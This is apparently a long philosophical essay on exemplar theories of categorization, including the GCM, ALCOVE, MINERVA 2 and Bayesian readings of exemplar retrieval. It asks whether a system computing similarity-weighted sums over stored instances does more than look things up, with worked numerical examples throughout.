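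He tested the idea on published data. In one study, by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, people learned to tell from individuals' age, education and marital status which of two clubs they belonged to. Each club had a prototype member whom participants did not see while learning. Afterwards, they were especially confident about which club the prototypes belonged to, but they were more confident of having seen certain frequently shown individuals than of having seen the prototypes. Other psychologists had taken this as evidence that people store both instances and something more abstract.

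The GCM needs only the stored instances. The prototype of the first club had a total similarity of 5.5 to all the stored individuals, against 14.9 for the frequently shown ones, so it seemed less familiar. But a larger share of its similarity was to members of its own club, so it was easier to classify. With a single adjustable number, the model ranked the individuals almost as people had, with correlations of 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition. However, people found one individual, whose features all marked him as belonging to neither club, much more familiar than the model predicted.

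Metcalfe and Fisher raised a second challenge. They argued that if recognition and classification use the same memories, people should be better at classifying the items they think they recognize. In their experiments the connection was weak and usually not statistically reliable. Nosofsky simulated one of the experiments 10,000 times with a single store of exemplars and also found practically no connection. This can happen because an animal that resembles many remembered dogs and many remembered cats will seem familiar but still be hard to classify.

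Nosofsky extended the approach to typicality, or how good an example of a category something seems. In an experiment by Bourne, a figure belonged to a category if it had exactly one of two critical features. In one version, figures with both features also belonged 75 per cent of the time. People almost always put figures with one feature in the category, and put figures with both there only 79 per cent of the time. Yet when they had to choose the better example, they picked the figure with both features 71 per cent of the time. Nosofsky suggested that people judge typicality by similarity to the category's own members, and ignore the non-members that make classification uncertain. His model predicted that people would pick the figure with both features 77 per cent of the time.

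These reanalyses show that one store of instances can produce patterns that seemed to require two, but not that people have only one. The model failed a strict statistical test on the typicality data, although it accounted for 96.1 per cent of the variance. It also needed a mismatch on a critical feature to count for about twice as much distance in classification as in typicality, which fits awkwardly with the idea that only the decision changes. Nosofsky noted that the two tests had different conditions. He also acknowledged that people may sometimes recognize things by searching their memories rather than by a general sense of familiarity.

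In 1986, the psychologist Hintzman published a theory of classification that he described as the exemplar approach taken to its logical extreme. He assumed that even what people learn through language goes into the same store of episodes as their other experiences, though his theory dealt only with learning from examples.

Gordon Logan's instance theory (1988) applies a similar idea to skill. Someone asked which letter comes three places after D will at first count through the alphabet. Each answer leaves a memory, and with practice one of these memories usually comes back before the person finishes counting. The person gets faster because having more memories makes it more likely that one will come back quickly. This is a weaker precedent than categorization, since recalling that D plus three is G looks a lot like reading an entry from a table, but it shows that psychologists are willing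 to explain skilled performance by retrieval.

### The precedent at full strength

Supporters of exemplar theories think retrieval matters because much else depends on categorizing. Medin and Schaffer begin by saying that people could not name things, talk about them or deal with them without grouping their experiences into classes. They call the retrieval of similar instances "in a sense, a device for reasoning by analogy".

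They also give a reason why an intelligent learner would keep instances. A child learning to tell dogs from cats will find size useful but not tameness, because both animals are usually tame. If she kept only a rule about size, she would have no information about tameness when she later had to tell dogs from wolves. If she remembers particular dogs, she can recall them and pay attention to their tameness instead.

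In an experiment by Lee Brooks that Medin and Schaffer describe, people first learned to pair complicated symbols with the names of animals or cities. Brooks told them only afterwards that the names divided into Old World and New World, and asked them to classify new symbols the same way. The results suggested that they did so by analogy with similar symbols they had learned. A table of the pairs they had studied would have had no entries for the new symbols, and it would have listed names rather than Old World or New World labels.

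People can also reason with retrieved instances. Someone who hears that all birds are canaries may think of a robin and reject the claim. Medin and Schaffer cite evidence from Holyoak and Glass that people often reject such sentences by retrieving a counterexample. The robin is stored in memory, but the person must also recognize that it contradicts the generalization.

The GCM's equation is a kernel sum. With s(x, a) as its kernel, the machine from the earlier dog-and-cat example outputs "dog" exactly when the GCM gives "dog" a probability above one half. In another common version of the model, similarity falls exponentially with the square of straight-line distance, which makes s(x, a) the Gaussian kernel. Other researchers have shown that the GCM and ALCOVE, Kruschke's exemplar network, are closely related to a standard kernel method.

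A defender of the lookup inference would therefore have to say that people are not thinking when they recognize an unfamiliar animal as a dog, and few psychologists would accept that. *Robert M. Nosofsky's home page* quotes a major review that called the GCM "one of the most influential formal models in all of psychology". The quotation is flattering, as one would expect there, but the model is central to the study of how people form concepts. Psychologists who reject it usually do so because they think it describes people wrongly, not because they think such a process couldn't be cognition.

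Hardly anyone seems to have made this whole argument in print. The exemplar theorists were arguing with other psychologists about people, and had no reason to defend machines against the charge that they are mindless. Medin and Schaffer came closest at the end of their paper, where they ask how to design a system for learning natural concepts. They recommend that it be able to learn by analogy, but add that a system that never abstracted rules when it could might be needlessly inefficient. They also consider it an advantage that the context model can learn loosely defined concepts "with a minimum of processing machinery", the sort of simplicity that Block would hold against his conversation machine three years later.

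## The case that the psychological precedent proves little

A critic can accept that people classify things by comparing them with remembered instances and still deny that this shows a kernel machine does more than look things up. Much the same equation describes a child on a swing and a lamp on a chain, but only the child enjoys the motion. The woman in the park and a kernel machine may differ just as much, even if similar equations describe how they classify things.

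### Retrieval as part of a mind

Comparing the animal with her aunt's dog is one of many steps the woman takes. She starts with the sight of it half hidden by a hedge, not with a list of measurements. She tells it apart from the leaves and looks at its muzzle because she has found muzzles useful before. Once she has taken it for a dog, she may call it, back away or look round for its owner.

Psychologists' models mostly cover that step. As Wills notes in *Models of Categorization*, they usually start from a ready-made description of the stimulus rather than at the retina. They usually end with a choice of category and seldom deal with what the person does next. The models Wills reviews also concern adults sorting abstract shapes, a task in which knowledge of the world is unlikely to help much.

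In ordinary life, people categorize things for the sake of what they do next. In *Concepts and Categories*, Medin and Rips give the example of someone who recognizes a flashlight that has a siren. She can add the siren to what she knows about flashlights and wonder whether a phone might have one too. She can also put the flashlight on a list of things to take on a night fishing trip. The GCM predicts only the probability that she will call it a flashlight.

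So the critic can say that a component of a mind need not be a mind. Someone who has memorized that 7 × 8 is 56 may retrieve the answer while working out how many chairs to order, and the retrieval is then part of her thinking. The multiplication table on a classroom wall contains the same answer but does not think. Perhaps comparison with exemplars is cognition in people only because of what they do with it, and a machine that only made such comparisons would be like the table.

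But the lookup inference also leaves out the rest of the system, since it starts from the form of a single process. If a similarity-weighted sum can be part of thinking in one system and not in another, then finding one in a network doesn't show that the network isn't thinking. To show that, the critic would have to find out what else the network does.

A defender of the inference could answer that its fourth line covers only systems that do "no more than" retrieve, and that the woman is no counterexample because she does a great deal more. This is a fair point, but it works only if a network does nothing but retrieve, and the kernel formula is weak evidence for that. The GCM's sum begins after perception, with each animal already described by a few useful dimensions. Domingos's sum begins with the raw picture, so if the network does anything like perception, the kernel already includes it.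 It is therefore misleading to treat the network's sum as the woman's sum with everything else removed.

### Where the similarity comes from

This is a problem for both sums, since each depends on a measure of similarity that something else has to supply. Hampton (2000) remarks in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization* that the idea that we put things into categories because we find them similar seems "non-controversial, if not circular". The philosopher Nelson Goodman went much further in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970), calling similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack".

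Goodman argued that calling two things similar means little until we say in what respect. If Mary says that John is like Bill, we don't know what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players. Goodman also described luggage at an airport, where a spectator may notice its colour and shape, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about its destination and owner. Each could give a different answer about which two bags are most alike.

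Counting shared properties doesn't solve the problem. Goodman treated a property as the set of things that have it. If every set counts as a property, then in a world of n things any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because each of the other n − 2 things can be in or out of a set that contains both. The hairless animal and the three dogs and two cats that the woman remembers make six things, so every pair shares 2⁴, or 16, properties, and the hairless animal has as much in common with either cat as with her aunt's dog. We could count only the important properties, but Goodman thought that importance changes with every shift of context or interest.

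The GCM avoids this difficulty by getting its similarities from people. Researchers ask participants how alike items are, or record how often participants confuse them, and then use multidimensional scaling to turn the data into a map. Wills compares the method to working out where towns are from the distances between them.

Suppose that people rate how different four animals seem, with higher numbers for greater differences:

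| Pair | Rated difference |
|---|---|
| Labrador and terrier | 3 |
| Leopard and house cat | 3 |
| Labrador and leopard | 4 |
| Terrier and house cat | 4 |
| Labrador and house cat | 5 |
| Terrier and leopard | 5 |

If the ratings are distances, the four animals form the corners of a rectangle three units wide and four units high. The short direction separates the large animals from the small ones, and the long direction separates the dogs from the cats. The scaling program has no information about size or species, so the researchers have to interpret the directions themselves. Real ratings are never this tidy, so the program looks for the positions whose distances match them most closely, preferably in only a few dimensions.

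The researchers then choose the attention weights that bring the model's predictions closest to participants' answers. These weights can change which animals count as similar, even though the model adds up similarities in the same way. If all the attention goes to size, the terrier and the house cat occupy the same point on the map, but if it all goes to the other dimension, the terrier coincides with the Labrador.

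This is a legitimate method. In his study of semicircles, for example, Nosofsky derived the map from mistakes in one task and used it to predict answers in another. But people have supplied both the map and the evidence for the weights before the model retrieves anything. The model then only has to convert distances into similarities, add them up and divide. A critic may reasonably suspect that most of the thinking happened earlier, and that a kernel machine with a crude kernel shares only the last and easiest part with the woman.

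Douglas Medin, one of the two psychologists who proposed the context model, later shared some of this worry. In 1985 he and Gregory Murphy argued that similarity is too flexible to define categories. People first have to select the attributes that matter, and that selection explains much of how they categorize. Similarity may therefore result from having a concept as much as it explains why people have it.

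Medin returned to the question with Goldstone and Gentner in *Respects for Similarity* (1993), which reports plenty of evidence that judgments of similarity change. People judged a raccoon and a snake to be much more alike when the experimenter mentioned pets. Beginners in physics grouped problems by their surface features, whereas experts grouped them by the principles needed to solve them. When asked why a cloud is like a sponge, a typical five-year-old says that both are round and fluffy, while a typical adult says that both hold water and release it later.

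On the other side, scaling produces stable maps that help predict how people categorize, and different people's similarity ratings agree fairly well. Medin and colleagues thought this wouldn't satisfy a determined critic, because researchers and participants may have a "hidden contract" to pick out the same features. We would then need to know why both pick those features.

Their answer is that the act of comparing two things helps settle the respects in which they are similar. They liken the things to dancers, each with a range of preferred steps, whose performance depends on their partner. Similarity can therefore be flexible without being arbitrary, as long as it changes systematically. This is a good defence of similarity as an explanation in psychology, but it is less helpful to the precedent, because it makes comparison a substantial mental process, which the GCM's equations summarize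 in a few numbers.

A better defense of the precedent is that similarity can be learned. Some exemplar models, such as Kruschke's ALCOVE, learn their attention weights from feedback, so researchers don't have to fit fixed weights to people's choices. Trained networks go further, because training partly determines which inputs they treat as alike. Wills notes that few models of categorization develop their own representations in hidden layers, the intermediate stages of a network. A network may therefore learn more of its own representation than the psychological model does. Domingos, however, doubts that networks learn much representation.

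It matters a great deal which kernel a machine has. Shahbazi, Raizada and Edelman (2016), in *Similarity, kernels, and the fundamental constraints on cognition*, treat estimating similarity as a basic challenge for anything that has to generalize from familiar cases to new ones. One of their examples is sorting rectangles by area when the machine receives only the length l and the width w. With the linear kernel, the output can only be a weighted sum of l and w plus a constant, which can't equal the area of every rectangle. But suppose the machine squares the linear kernel and has stored three rectangles, measuring 1 × 1, 2 × 1 and 1 × 2, with the weights 5, −1 and −1. Its output is

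5(l + w)² − (2l + w)² − (l + 2w)² = 2lw

This is exactly twice the area of any rectangle, including ones far larger than those the machine has stored. A 3 × 4 rectangle gives 245 − 100 − 121 = 24. The machine still computes a weighted sum over stored examples, but the squared kernel lets that sum multiply length by width.

So the critic is right that the difficult part may be measuring similarity. That is also a problem for the lookup inference, because a "similarity-weighted sum" can use a crude measure of similarity or a sophisticated one. Whether a network deserves any credit then depends on how it got its kernel and what the kernel can do, and its likeness to exemplar theory doesn't settle either question.

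### A quarter or a pizza

People may not always categorize by similarity, even when it is measured well. The psychologist Lance Rips published an experiment in 1989 that seemed to show this. He asked participants for the largest size they would expect in one category and the smallest in another, then described an object exactly halfway between the two. In the best-known case, the categories were quarters (the US coin, about an inch across) and pizzas, and the object was round and three inches in diameter. One group judged which category the object was more similar to, and another judged which it was more likely to belong to.

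The first group favoured the quarter and the second favoured the pizza. The second group's choice makes sense, because a pizza can be almost any size, whereas quarters are made to a fixed size well under three inches. Rips concluded that people weren't basing their decisions about category membership on similarity.

A small calculation shows why the result is awkward for the GCM. Suppose someone has stored four quarters, all one inch across, and four pizzas measuring 5, 8, 11 and 14 inches. The three-inch object differs by two inches from every quarter and from the smallest pizza, but by more from the other pizzas. With the sensitivity c set at 0.5, its total similarity is 1.47 to the quarters and 0.47 to the pizzas. The model therefore predicts the answer "quarter" with a probability of about 0.76, which matches the group that judged similarity but not the group that judged membership.

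Exemplar theorists have answered that sensitivity may differ between categories. People know that quarters hardly vary, so they may require a new object to match the stored quarters almost exactly, while being more tolerant with pizzas. If c rises to 2 for the quarters and stays at 0.5 for the pizzas, the quarters' total falls to 0.07 and the probability of answering "pizza" becomes 0.87. The theorists also showed that a learner who wants to classify as many new items correctly as possible should use a lower sensitivity for the more variable category. They admitted adding this extension after seeing the results, but it had some independent support. In experiments by Koen Lamberts, people learned to sort drawn faces into two families, then classified new faces described as either brothers or cousins of the ones they had seen. People required a closer resemblance when the new faces were described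 as brothers.

A critic will point out that participants' knowledge of families set the sensitivity in Lamberts's experiments, so the stored faces alone don't explain the results. Stored instances could be enough for quarters, since a few hundred of them are good evidence that quarters don't vary.

Exemplar theorists also denied that the similarity people report is the quantity their model adds up. Rips and Collins had shown participants a chart of daily high temperatures from February and August combined, which had two humps with a gap between them. Participants rated temperatures near the middle as most similar to the whole set, but those in the humps as most likely to belong to it. Summed similarity to the individual days is also high in the humps, so the model fits the membership judgements. But when people rate an item's similarity to a whole category, they don't seem to be computing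 the GCM's sum. This distinction protects the model against Rips's argument, although it also makes "similarity" a more technical term than the precedent's supporters may have had in mind.

Later experiments suggest that people can switch between ways of categorizing. Stewart and Chater's *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization* reports that Smith and Sloman found Rips's split only when people had to justify their decisions aloud. Other psychologists then found that knowledge of causes affected categorization much more than similarity even when nobody had to think aloud.

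Stewart and Chater ran a test with categories that participants learned from scratch, so that they couldn't rely on their knowledge of coins. Sixty-four students learned to classify circles by the position of a dot on the edge. The dots of one category were tightly bunched, with a standard deviation of 11 degrees, and those of the other were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 28 degrees. The students then classified a circle whose dot lay exactly in the middle of the gap between the categories.

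When the students had studied the circles one at a time, as in most such experiments, they tended to put the new circle in the tightly bunched category, as the GCM predicts. When the researchers made the difference in spread more noticeable, the students chose the other category. In further experiments, varying the size of that difference changed the students' choices in ways that neither an exemplar model nor a model based on each category's distribution could explain. The exemplar model did well under the conditions psychologists usually use to test it, but less well once people noticed how the categories differed as a whole.

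### Concepts that explain and combine

Murphy and Medin (1985) gave a more general reason to expect such limits. They argued that concepts are parts of theories about the world, and that people choose the concept that best explains what they see. For example, a patient's fever and rash may look exactly like the measles cases a doctor remembers from last week. The doctor may still diagnose a drug reaction, because the patient began taking a drug on Monday and a reaction to it better explains the symptoms.

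Exemplar theorists partly concede this point. They have limited their strongest claims to perceptual categories that people learn from individual examples, using whatever strategy they like, and have left open how far the theory applies when people bring prior knowledge or deal with abstract ideas. Even for laboratory categories, the theory has rivals, including models that combine exemplars with rules or prototypes. But exemplar theorists can add that prior knowledge may work through the exemplar process, by changing attention and sensitivity. Once the doctor has the drug in mind, she may attend to the timing of the rash and recall other patients who reacted to a new medicine. That could explain how she reaches the diagnosis, but not why she thought of the drug.

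Another objection, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that concepts based on similarity don't combine properly. Medin and Rips explain that combination matters because nearly every sentence we meet is new to us, so we can't have learned its meaning as a single chunk. We seem to build it from the meanings of the words and the grammar. We can do the same with phrases such as "trout flashlight", which on a fishing trip would presumably mean a flashlight for catching trout, but elsewhere might mean one with a picture of a trout on it.

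Prototype theories have trouble explaining how concepts combine. A typical pet is something like a dog and a typical fish something like a trout, but the typical pet fish is a goldfish, and there is no obvious way to get a goldfish by combining the other two. Exemplar theories can explain this case more easily, because a person who has stored individual goldfish as both pets and fish can retrieve the instances that belong to both categories. That explanation doesn't work for "trout flashlight", because hardly anyone has stored an instance of one. Remembered trout and remembered flashlights may suggest what the phrase could mean, but some process still has to combine them in the right way.

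In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) suggest treating a concept as an atom, a mental symbol with no internal parts, linked to several kinds of information. The atoms for "trout" and "flashlight" could then combine much as words do, while the exemplars linked to them help us recognize trout and flashlights when we see them. If this is right, exemplar theory can be true of recognition even though Fodor is right about combination.

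It also limits what the precedent can support. Recognizing a flashlight may still be a real case of kernel-like cognition, but people who ask whether a language model understands anything are usually asking about sentences, and on this account understanding a sentence takes more than comparing things with remembered instances.

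## Is weighting by similarity more than lookup?

Line 2 of the lookup inference is the claim that a system whose output is a similarity-weighted sum only retrieves what it has stored. Recognition is a fair test of this claim because it is where exemplar theory does best. Much of the evidence comes from the models' equations. When the sensitivity c is very high, an exemplar model can behave almost exactly like a lookup table, but at lower values line 2 is hard to defend.

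### One sum and two choice rules

Kruschke's *ALCOVE* (1990) describes an exemplar network that scores each category by a weighted sum of the new item's similarities to the training exemplars, with similarity computed as in the GCM. The weights can be negative, so similarity to a remembered cat can lower the score for "dog" as well as raise the score for "cat".

The GCM and ALCOVE differ in how they turn their sums into probabilities. If S_A and S_B are the GCM's total similarities to categories A and B, its choice rule is

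P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln S_A − ln S_B)))

ALCOVE takes the exponential of each category's score, f_A or f_B, before dividing:

P(A) = exp(φf_A) / (exp(φf_A) + exp(φf_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ(f_A − f_B)))

The constant φ sets how strongly a difference in scores affects the model's choice probabilities. Both rules end with the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which converts any number z into a probability. It gives 0.5 when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. In ALCOVE, f_A − f_B is a weighted sum of similarities to the exemplars, so the model is a kernel machine with the logistic function as its last step, which statisticians call kernel logistic regression. The GCM applies the same function to the difference between the logarithms of its totals.

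The logarithms matter most for unfamiliar items. Suppose category A has exemplars at 1 and 2 on some scale, category B has its only exemplar at 4, and the new item is at 2.8. Let φ be 1, and let each exemplar have a weight of 1 for its own category and 0 for the other.

| | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total similarity to A | 0.615 | 0.000335 |
| Total similarity to B | 0.301 | 0.000006 |
| P(A) in the GCM | 0.67 | 0.98 |
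| P(A) under ALCOVE's rule | 0.58 | 0.50 |

With c at 10, the new item is hardly similar to any exemplar. The GCM depends on the ratio of the totals, and A's total is still about 55 times as large as B's, so it almost always chooses the category of the nearest exemplar, the A at 2. ALCOVE's rule depends on the difference between the totals, which is now only about 0.0003, so it chooses almost at random.

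If φ is also 10, ALCOVE's rule gives an item at exactly 2 a probability above 0.999 of being an A, while the item at 2.8 stays at 0.50. The rule is then a lookup table that responds at chance when an item has no entry. The GCM never becomes such a table, however high its sensitivity, because one exemplar is nearly always closer to the item than the others.

The models' predictions also differ for items far from the exemplars, even at moderate sensitivity. When c is 1, the GCM gives an item at −10 a 0.96 probability of being an A, but ALCOVE's rule gives it 0.50. Some researchers who study animals say that an animal has learned a category, rather than just learned to tell certain stimuli apart, if it easily sorts new items that are clearly on one side of the boundary. The GCM can sort such items without storing a boundary, so it meets this criterion.

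So a lookup table is a limiting case of one of these models. Anyone defending line 2 for the rest of the range would have to argue that lower sensitivity only makes the lookup less precise.

### Generalizing and mixing things up

On that view, an item at 2.8 gets the answer for 2 because the system has mistaken one for the other. Psychologists have taken this possibility seriously. A dog that has learned to salivate at a tone of 1,000 hertz will also salivate, though less, at neighbouring tones. The dog may be confusing the tones, or it may be able to tell them apart but treat them as alike, which is what the psychologist Roger Shepard meant by generalization.

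In the early 1960s, Shepard and his colleagues tested a simple account of categorization as rote learning. In this account, people learn a category as they would learn a separate name for each item, except that several items share a label. The GCM grew out of this account and reduces to a model of rote naming when every item has its own category. But as in Nosofsky's study of the semicircles, the GCM needed attention weights as well as confusions between items to explain how people categorize.

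Shepard also found that, across many experiments, generalization in people and animals fell roughly exponentially with distance in psychological space, a pattern now called the universal law of generalization. The GCM's similarity function, exp(−c·d), has the same shape. In 1987 Shepard gave a reason to expect this shape. Shi, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) restate his reasoning as a probability problem in *Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference*.

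Suppose a berry makes someone ill, and he wonders whether a slightly larger one would too. Berries within some range of sizes are presumably bad, but he doesn't know how wide the range is or where it begins. If the range is s millimetres wide and the first berry is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the chance that it also includes a berry x millimetres larger is 1 − x/s, or 0 if x is greater than s. Suppose he considers widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 millimetres equally likely. Averaging over them gives a chance of 0.53 for a berry 1 millimetre larger, 0.31 for 2 millimetres and 0.13 for 4. The curve falls steeply at first and then levels off, much as an exponential does. For some distributions of widths, it is exactly exponential.

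Shepard's argument shows that a learner who can tell two berries apart still has good reason to treat them alike, and to do so less as the difference grows. It doesn't show that anyone calculates this way. A lookup that confuses similar items might produce the same curve, but the curve alone isn't evidence of confusion.

The sum over exemplars also has a statistical meaning. Each exemplar contributes most at its own location and less farther away, and the total at any point estimates how common members of the category are there. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation. *Categorization as probability density estimation* (Ashby and Alfonso-Reese, 1995) showed that most popular exemplar models are equivalent to a classifier that estimates each category's distribution in this way, along with how common the category is overall, and that the models predict essentially optimal performance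 in most applications.

Both estimates contribute to the 0.67 in the example. The new item's average similarity to the exemplars is 0.307 for A and 0.301 for B, so its position hardly favours either category. The model favours A mainly because it stores two A exemplars and only one B.

Prototype models also estimate distributions, but they assume a particular shape in advance. This helps a learner who has seen only a few examples, if the assumption is right. Exemplar models assume less, so they can draw more complex boundaries. Rosseel (1996), in *Connectionist Models of Categorization*, worked out an intermediate model that represents a category as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions.

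A density estimate gives values for points between exemplars, though those values may be wrong. A lookup table has entries only for the exemplars themselves, so a system that estimates well between them is doing more than lookup.

### How an exemplar model can learn by rote

An exemplar model can estimate badly if its heaps are too narrow. Suppose someone mislabelled an A at 1.5 as a B, so the model has As at 1 and 2 and Bs at 1.5 and 4. With c at 1, the GCM still gives a new item at 1.4 a 0.55 probability of being an A, because the correctly labelled neighbours outweigh the mistake. Raising c to 10 narrows the heaps, and the probability falls to 0.05. The model now fits every stored label, including the wrong one, and so tends to mislabel new items near the mistake. Statisticians call this overfitting. If c is too low, distant exemplars count for too much and the boundary between the categories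 ends up in the wrong place. In machine learning, people often choose the width by hiding some of the examples and checking which setting best predicts their labels from the rest.

Learned weights make rote learning possible at almost any sensitivity. Let K be the table of similarities between every pair of exemplars, w the list of weights and f the list of outputs the model should produce for the exemplars. The actual outputs are K multiplied by w, so the weights that get every exemplar exactly right are

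w = K⁻¹f

For the exponential and Gaussian kernels, this solution exists whenever no two exemplars coincide, even if the labels are random. The model can then reproduce every label although there was no category to learn.

The weights often show what has gone wrong. Suppose two items have a similarity of 0.99 to each other and 1 to themselves, but their outputs should be +1 and −1. Because these similarities differ by only 0.01, the model needs weights of 100 and −100 to produce the right outputs. Such large weights override the assumption that similar items should usually get similar outputs. They also make the model fragile, because an error of 0.01 in measuring a new item's similarity to one of the two would change the new item's output by 1.

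Regularization prevents this by penalizing large weights. Instead of minimizing only the error on the exemplars, the learner minimizes

squared errors + λ × squared weights

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.01, the best weights for the two items are about 1 and −1, and the outputs are only about 0.01 and −0.01. The learner has practically given up on telling the two apart. If both items should have had the output +1, the same penalty would have let the model produce 0.997 for each. It barely affects what similar items have in common, but it makes exceptions expensive.

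Stopping the training early has a similar effect. If gradient descent starts with both weights at 0, the error shrinks about 40,000 times as fast when the two items share a label as when they have opposite ones. ALCOVE learns by gradient descent, so whether it learns by rote depends partly on how it is trained. With repeated training on the same few exemplars, it can eventually fit them all, whatever their labels. If it learns in small steps and each item is new, no single item can change the weights much, and each error measures how well the model has generalized to an unseen item.

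Attention can also move ALCOVE away from rote learning. In one of Kruschke's simulations, most items followed a simple rule about their position on one dimension, but two exceptions lay near the boundary and appeared four times as often as the rule-following items. ALCOVE was better on the exceptions at first, because it built up their associations faster. It then shifted attention away from the irrelevant dimension and became better on the rule-following items, although it never stored the rule. Kruschke had not yet compared this simulation with people's learning and called it only a provocative demonstration.

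Kernel machines can generalize beyond the examples they store. Support vector machines, which are kernel machines that use regularization, once beat the best hand-tuned neural network at reading handwritten digits that neither had seen before. They also keep only some of their training examples. Critics of exemplar theory have long suspected that a learner that only remembers instances can't generalize, and they are right about models with a very narrow kernel or unrestrained weights.

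### A summary that nobody stored

So far the output has been a category label that was already attached to the stored exemplars. A defender of line 2 could say that the model retrieves old labels and tallies them. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) describes a form of retrieval that can return something no stored memory contains.

His simulation, MINERVA 2, stores every experience as a separate list of features, each marked +1, −1 or 0 for unknown. A cue goes to all the memories at once. Each becomes active in proportion to the cube of its similarity to the cue, so a memory with a similarity of 0.8 is 64 times as active as one with a similarity of 0.2. The model then multiplies each memory's features by its activation and adds up the results to produce what Hintzman calls the echo.

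Suppose the woman in the park has met only three dogs, and her memories record whether each was furry, barked, was knee-high and wagged its tail. The first was hairless, the second never barked and the third was tiny, but each had the other three features. With 1 for yes and −1 for no, the memories are (−1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, 1). If the cue is the word "dog", all three respond equally and the echo is proportional to their sum, (1, 1, 1, 3). It describes a furry, barking, knee-high dog that wags its tail, although she has never met a dog with all four features.

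Hintzman tested this on a larger scale. He generated three prototypes with 13 features each and stored three distorted versions of one, six of another and nine of the third, but not the prototypes themselves. Each distorted version reversed four of its prototype's features. When he used the category's name as the cue, the echo's average correlation with the prototype was 0.62 for the category with three members, 0.73 for six and 0.79 for nine. In one example from the largest category, only one feature in the echo had the wrong sign, so the echo was closer to the prototype than any stored item.

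Adding the memories together is essential. Hintzman's earlier model, MINERVA 1, classified a new item by its nearest neighbour, so it could not produce a summary that wasn't already stored. Earlier theories treated a prototype as a separate, permanent record, which could not change with the cue. An echo does change, because each cue, such as "small dog", activates a different mixture of memories. Hintzman thought this might help explain why a word like "eat" suggests different things when a termite eats and when a princess does.

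The first echo is often unclear. When Hintzman gave the model a prototype to retrieve the category's name, the name came back blurred. He then used each echo as the next cue, and after three or four rounds the model usually settled on a nearly perfect copy of one of the stored names, though sometimes the wrong one. Retrieval here takes several steps, and each depends on the result of the one before.

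A sceptic can fairly say that MINERVA 2 only averages its memories on demand, and that averaging is simple. Hintzman acknowledged that lists of features can't capture the structure of everyday knowledge, and that nobody had yet shown that this kind of abstraction would work with structured information. He also thought that some retrieval is close to lookup. In an experiment by Potter and Faulconer, people heard a phrase such as "roasted turkey" and judged whether a picture matched it. They were faster when the picture showed a roasted turkey than when it showed an ordinary one, and this advantage was much greater for familiar phrases than for unfamiliar ones such as "broken screwdriver". Hintzman suggested that people look up the meanings of familiar phrases directly but have to construct the meanings of unfamiliar ones.

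### Remembered cases as evidence

Shi and colleagues make the stronger claim that exemplar retrieval can approximate Bayesian inference. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The reasoner then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Doing this exactly can be very laborious because there may be a huge number of hypotheses.

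Statisticians often use a shortcut called importance sampling. They draw a manageable number of cases from a convenient distribution, such as the prior, and give more weight to the cases that fit the evidence better. The estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = Σⱼ fⱼ p(x | xⱼ) / Σⱼ p(x | xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is a sampled case, fⱼ is whatever the reasoner wants to know about it, and p(x | xⱼ) is the probability of observing x if xⱼ is the true case. If fⱼ is 1 for members of category A and 0 for all others, and p(x | xⱼ) is proportional to similarity, the formula is the GCM's choice rule.

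The match requires the exemplars to be a sample from the prior, which they roughly are if people store things as they come across them. It also requires similarity to be proportional to the likelihood, which it could be if the observation is a noisy version of the original. In the earlier example, 2.8 might be a rough reading of an item's true position, with large errors less likely than small ones. The GCM's 0.67 is then an estimate of the probability that the item is an A, though a poor one because it uses only three exemplars.

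The same method can answer questions that have little to do with categories. Suppose a cake has been in the oven for 35 minutes, and a visitor wants to guess its total baking time. She remembers cakes that took 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and can rule out 20 and 30. If she was equally likely to arrive at any moment of the bake, her chance of arriving at a particular minute is smaller for a longer bake. The remaining cakes therefore get weights of 1/40, 1/60 and 1/90, or 47, 32 and 21 per cent of the total. She guesses 40 minutes, the remembered time closest to the middle of this distribution. If the cake had already been in the oven for 50 minutes, she would guess 60.

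Shi and colleagues simulated such predictions for cakes, human lifespans, film takings and the reigns of pharaohs, among other things, and compared them with people's answers from an earlier study. On their error scale, the exact Bayesian calculation differed from people's answers by a total of 6.3, compared with 7.1 for a version with ten remembered cases and 8.3 for one with five. They also simulated how English speakers hear vowels, which people tend to perceive as closer to the centre of a vowel category than they are. Ten stored sounds were enough to produce this effect, and 50 closely reproduced the combined results of 18 listeners.

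In another simulation, the stored items were hypotheses rather than instances. People saw one or more numbers between 1 and 100 from an unknown set and judged which others belonged to it. The exact calculation used 6,412 hypotheses, such as "even numbers" and "numbers from 52 to 60". A sample of 50 was enough to account for people's judgements. But when the numbers were 81, 25, 4 and 36, the educated participants consistently recognized them as squares, while the simulation failed to do so whenever its sample didn't include the hypothesis "square numbers".

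This last case is a weaker precedent for kernel machines. Shi and colleagues point out that its weights can no longer be naturally interpreted as similarity, because they measure how well a hypothesis explains the evidence. The broader result therefore supports the claim that weighted retrieval can do useful inference, but not that similarity alone is enough.

The approximation works well when the evidence changes the prior only modestly, because many of the stored cases then remain relevant. If the evidence points to something the reasoner has hardly ever encountered, a few memories get nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable. All five simulations involved sparse or noisy evidence, which suits the method. The method also works better when the set of hypotheses is fixed than when every observation creates new ones. These limits are reasons to doubt that exemplar retrieval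 could account for reasoning in general, but it does approximate inference, which a lookup table does not.

### How elementary is too elementary?

Block objected that his conversation machine's processing was too elementary. ALCOVE's rule with very high sensitivity fails his test just as clearly, because it either finds the matching item or guesses. The GCM with the same sensitivity is a borderline case. It copies the nearest exemplar's label, which is hardly more than lookup unless measuring the distance is itself demanding.

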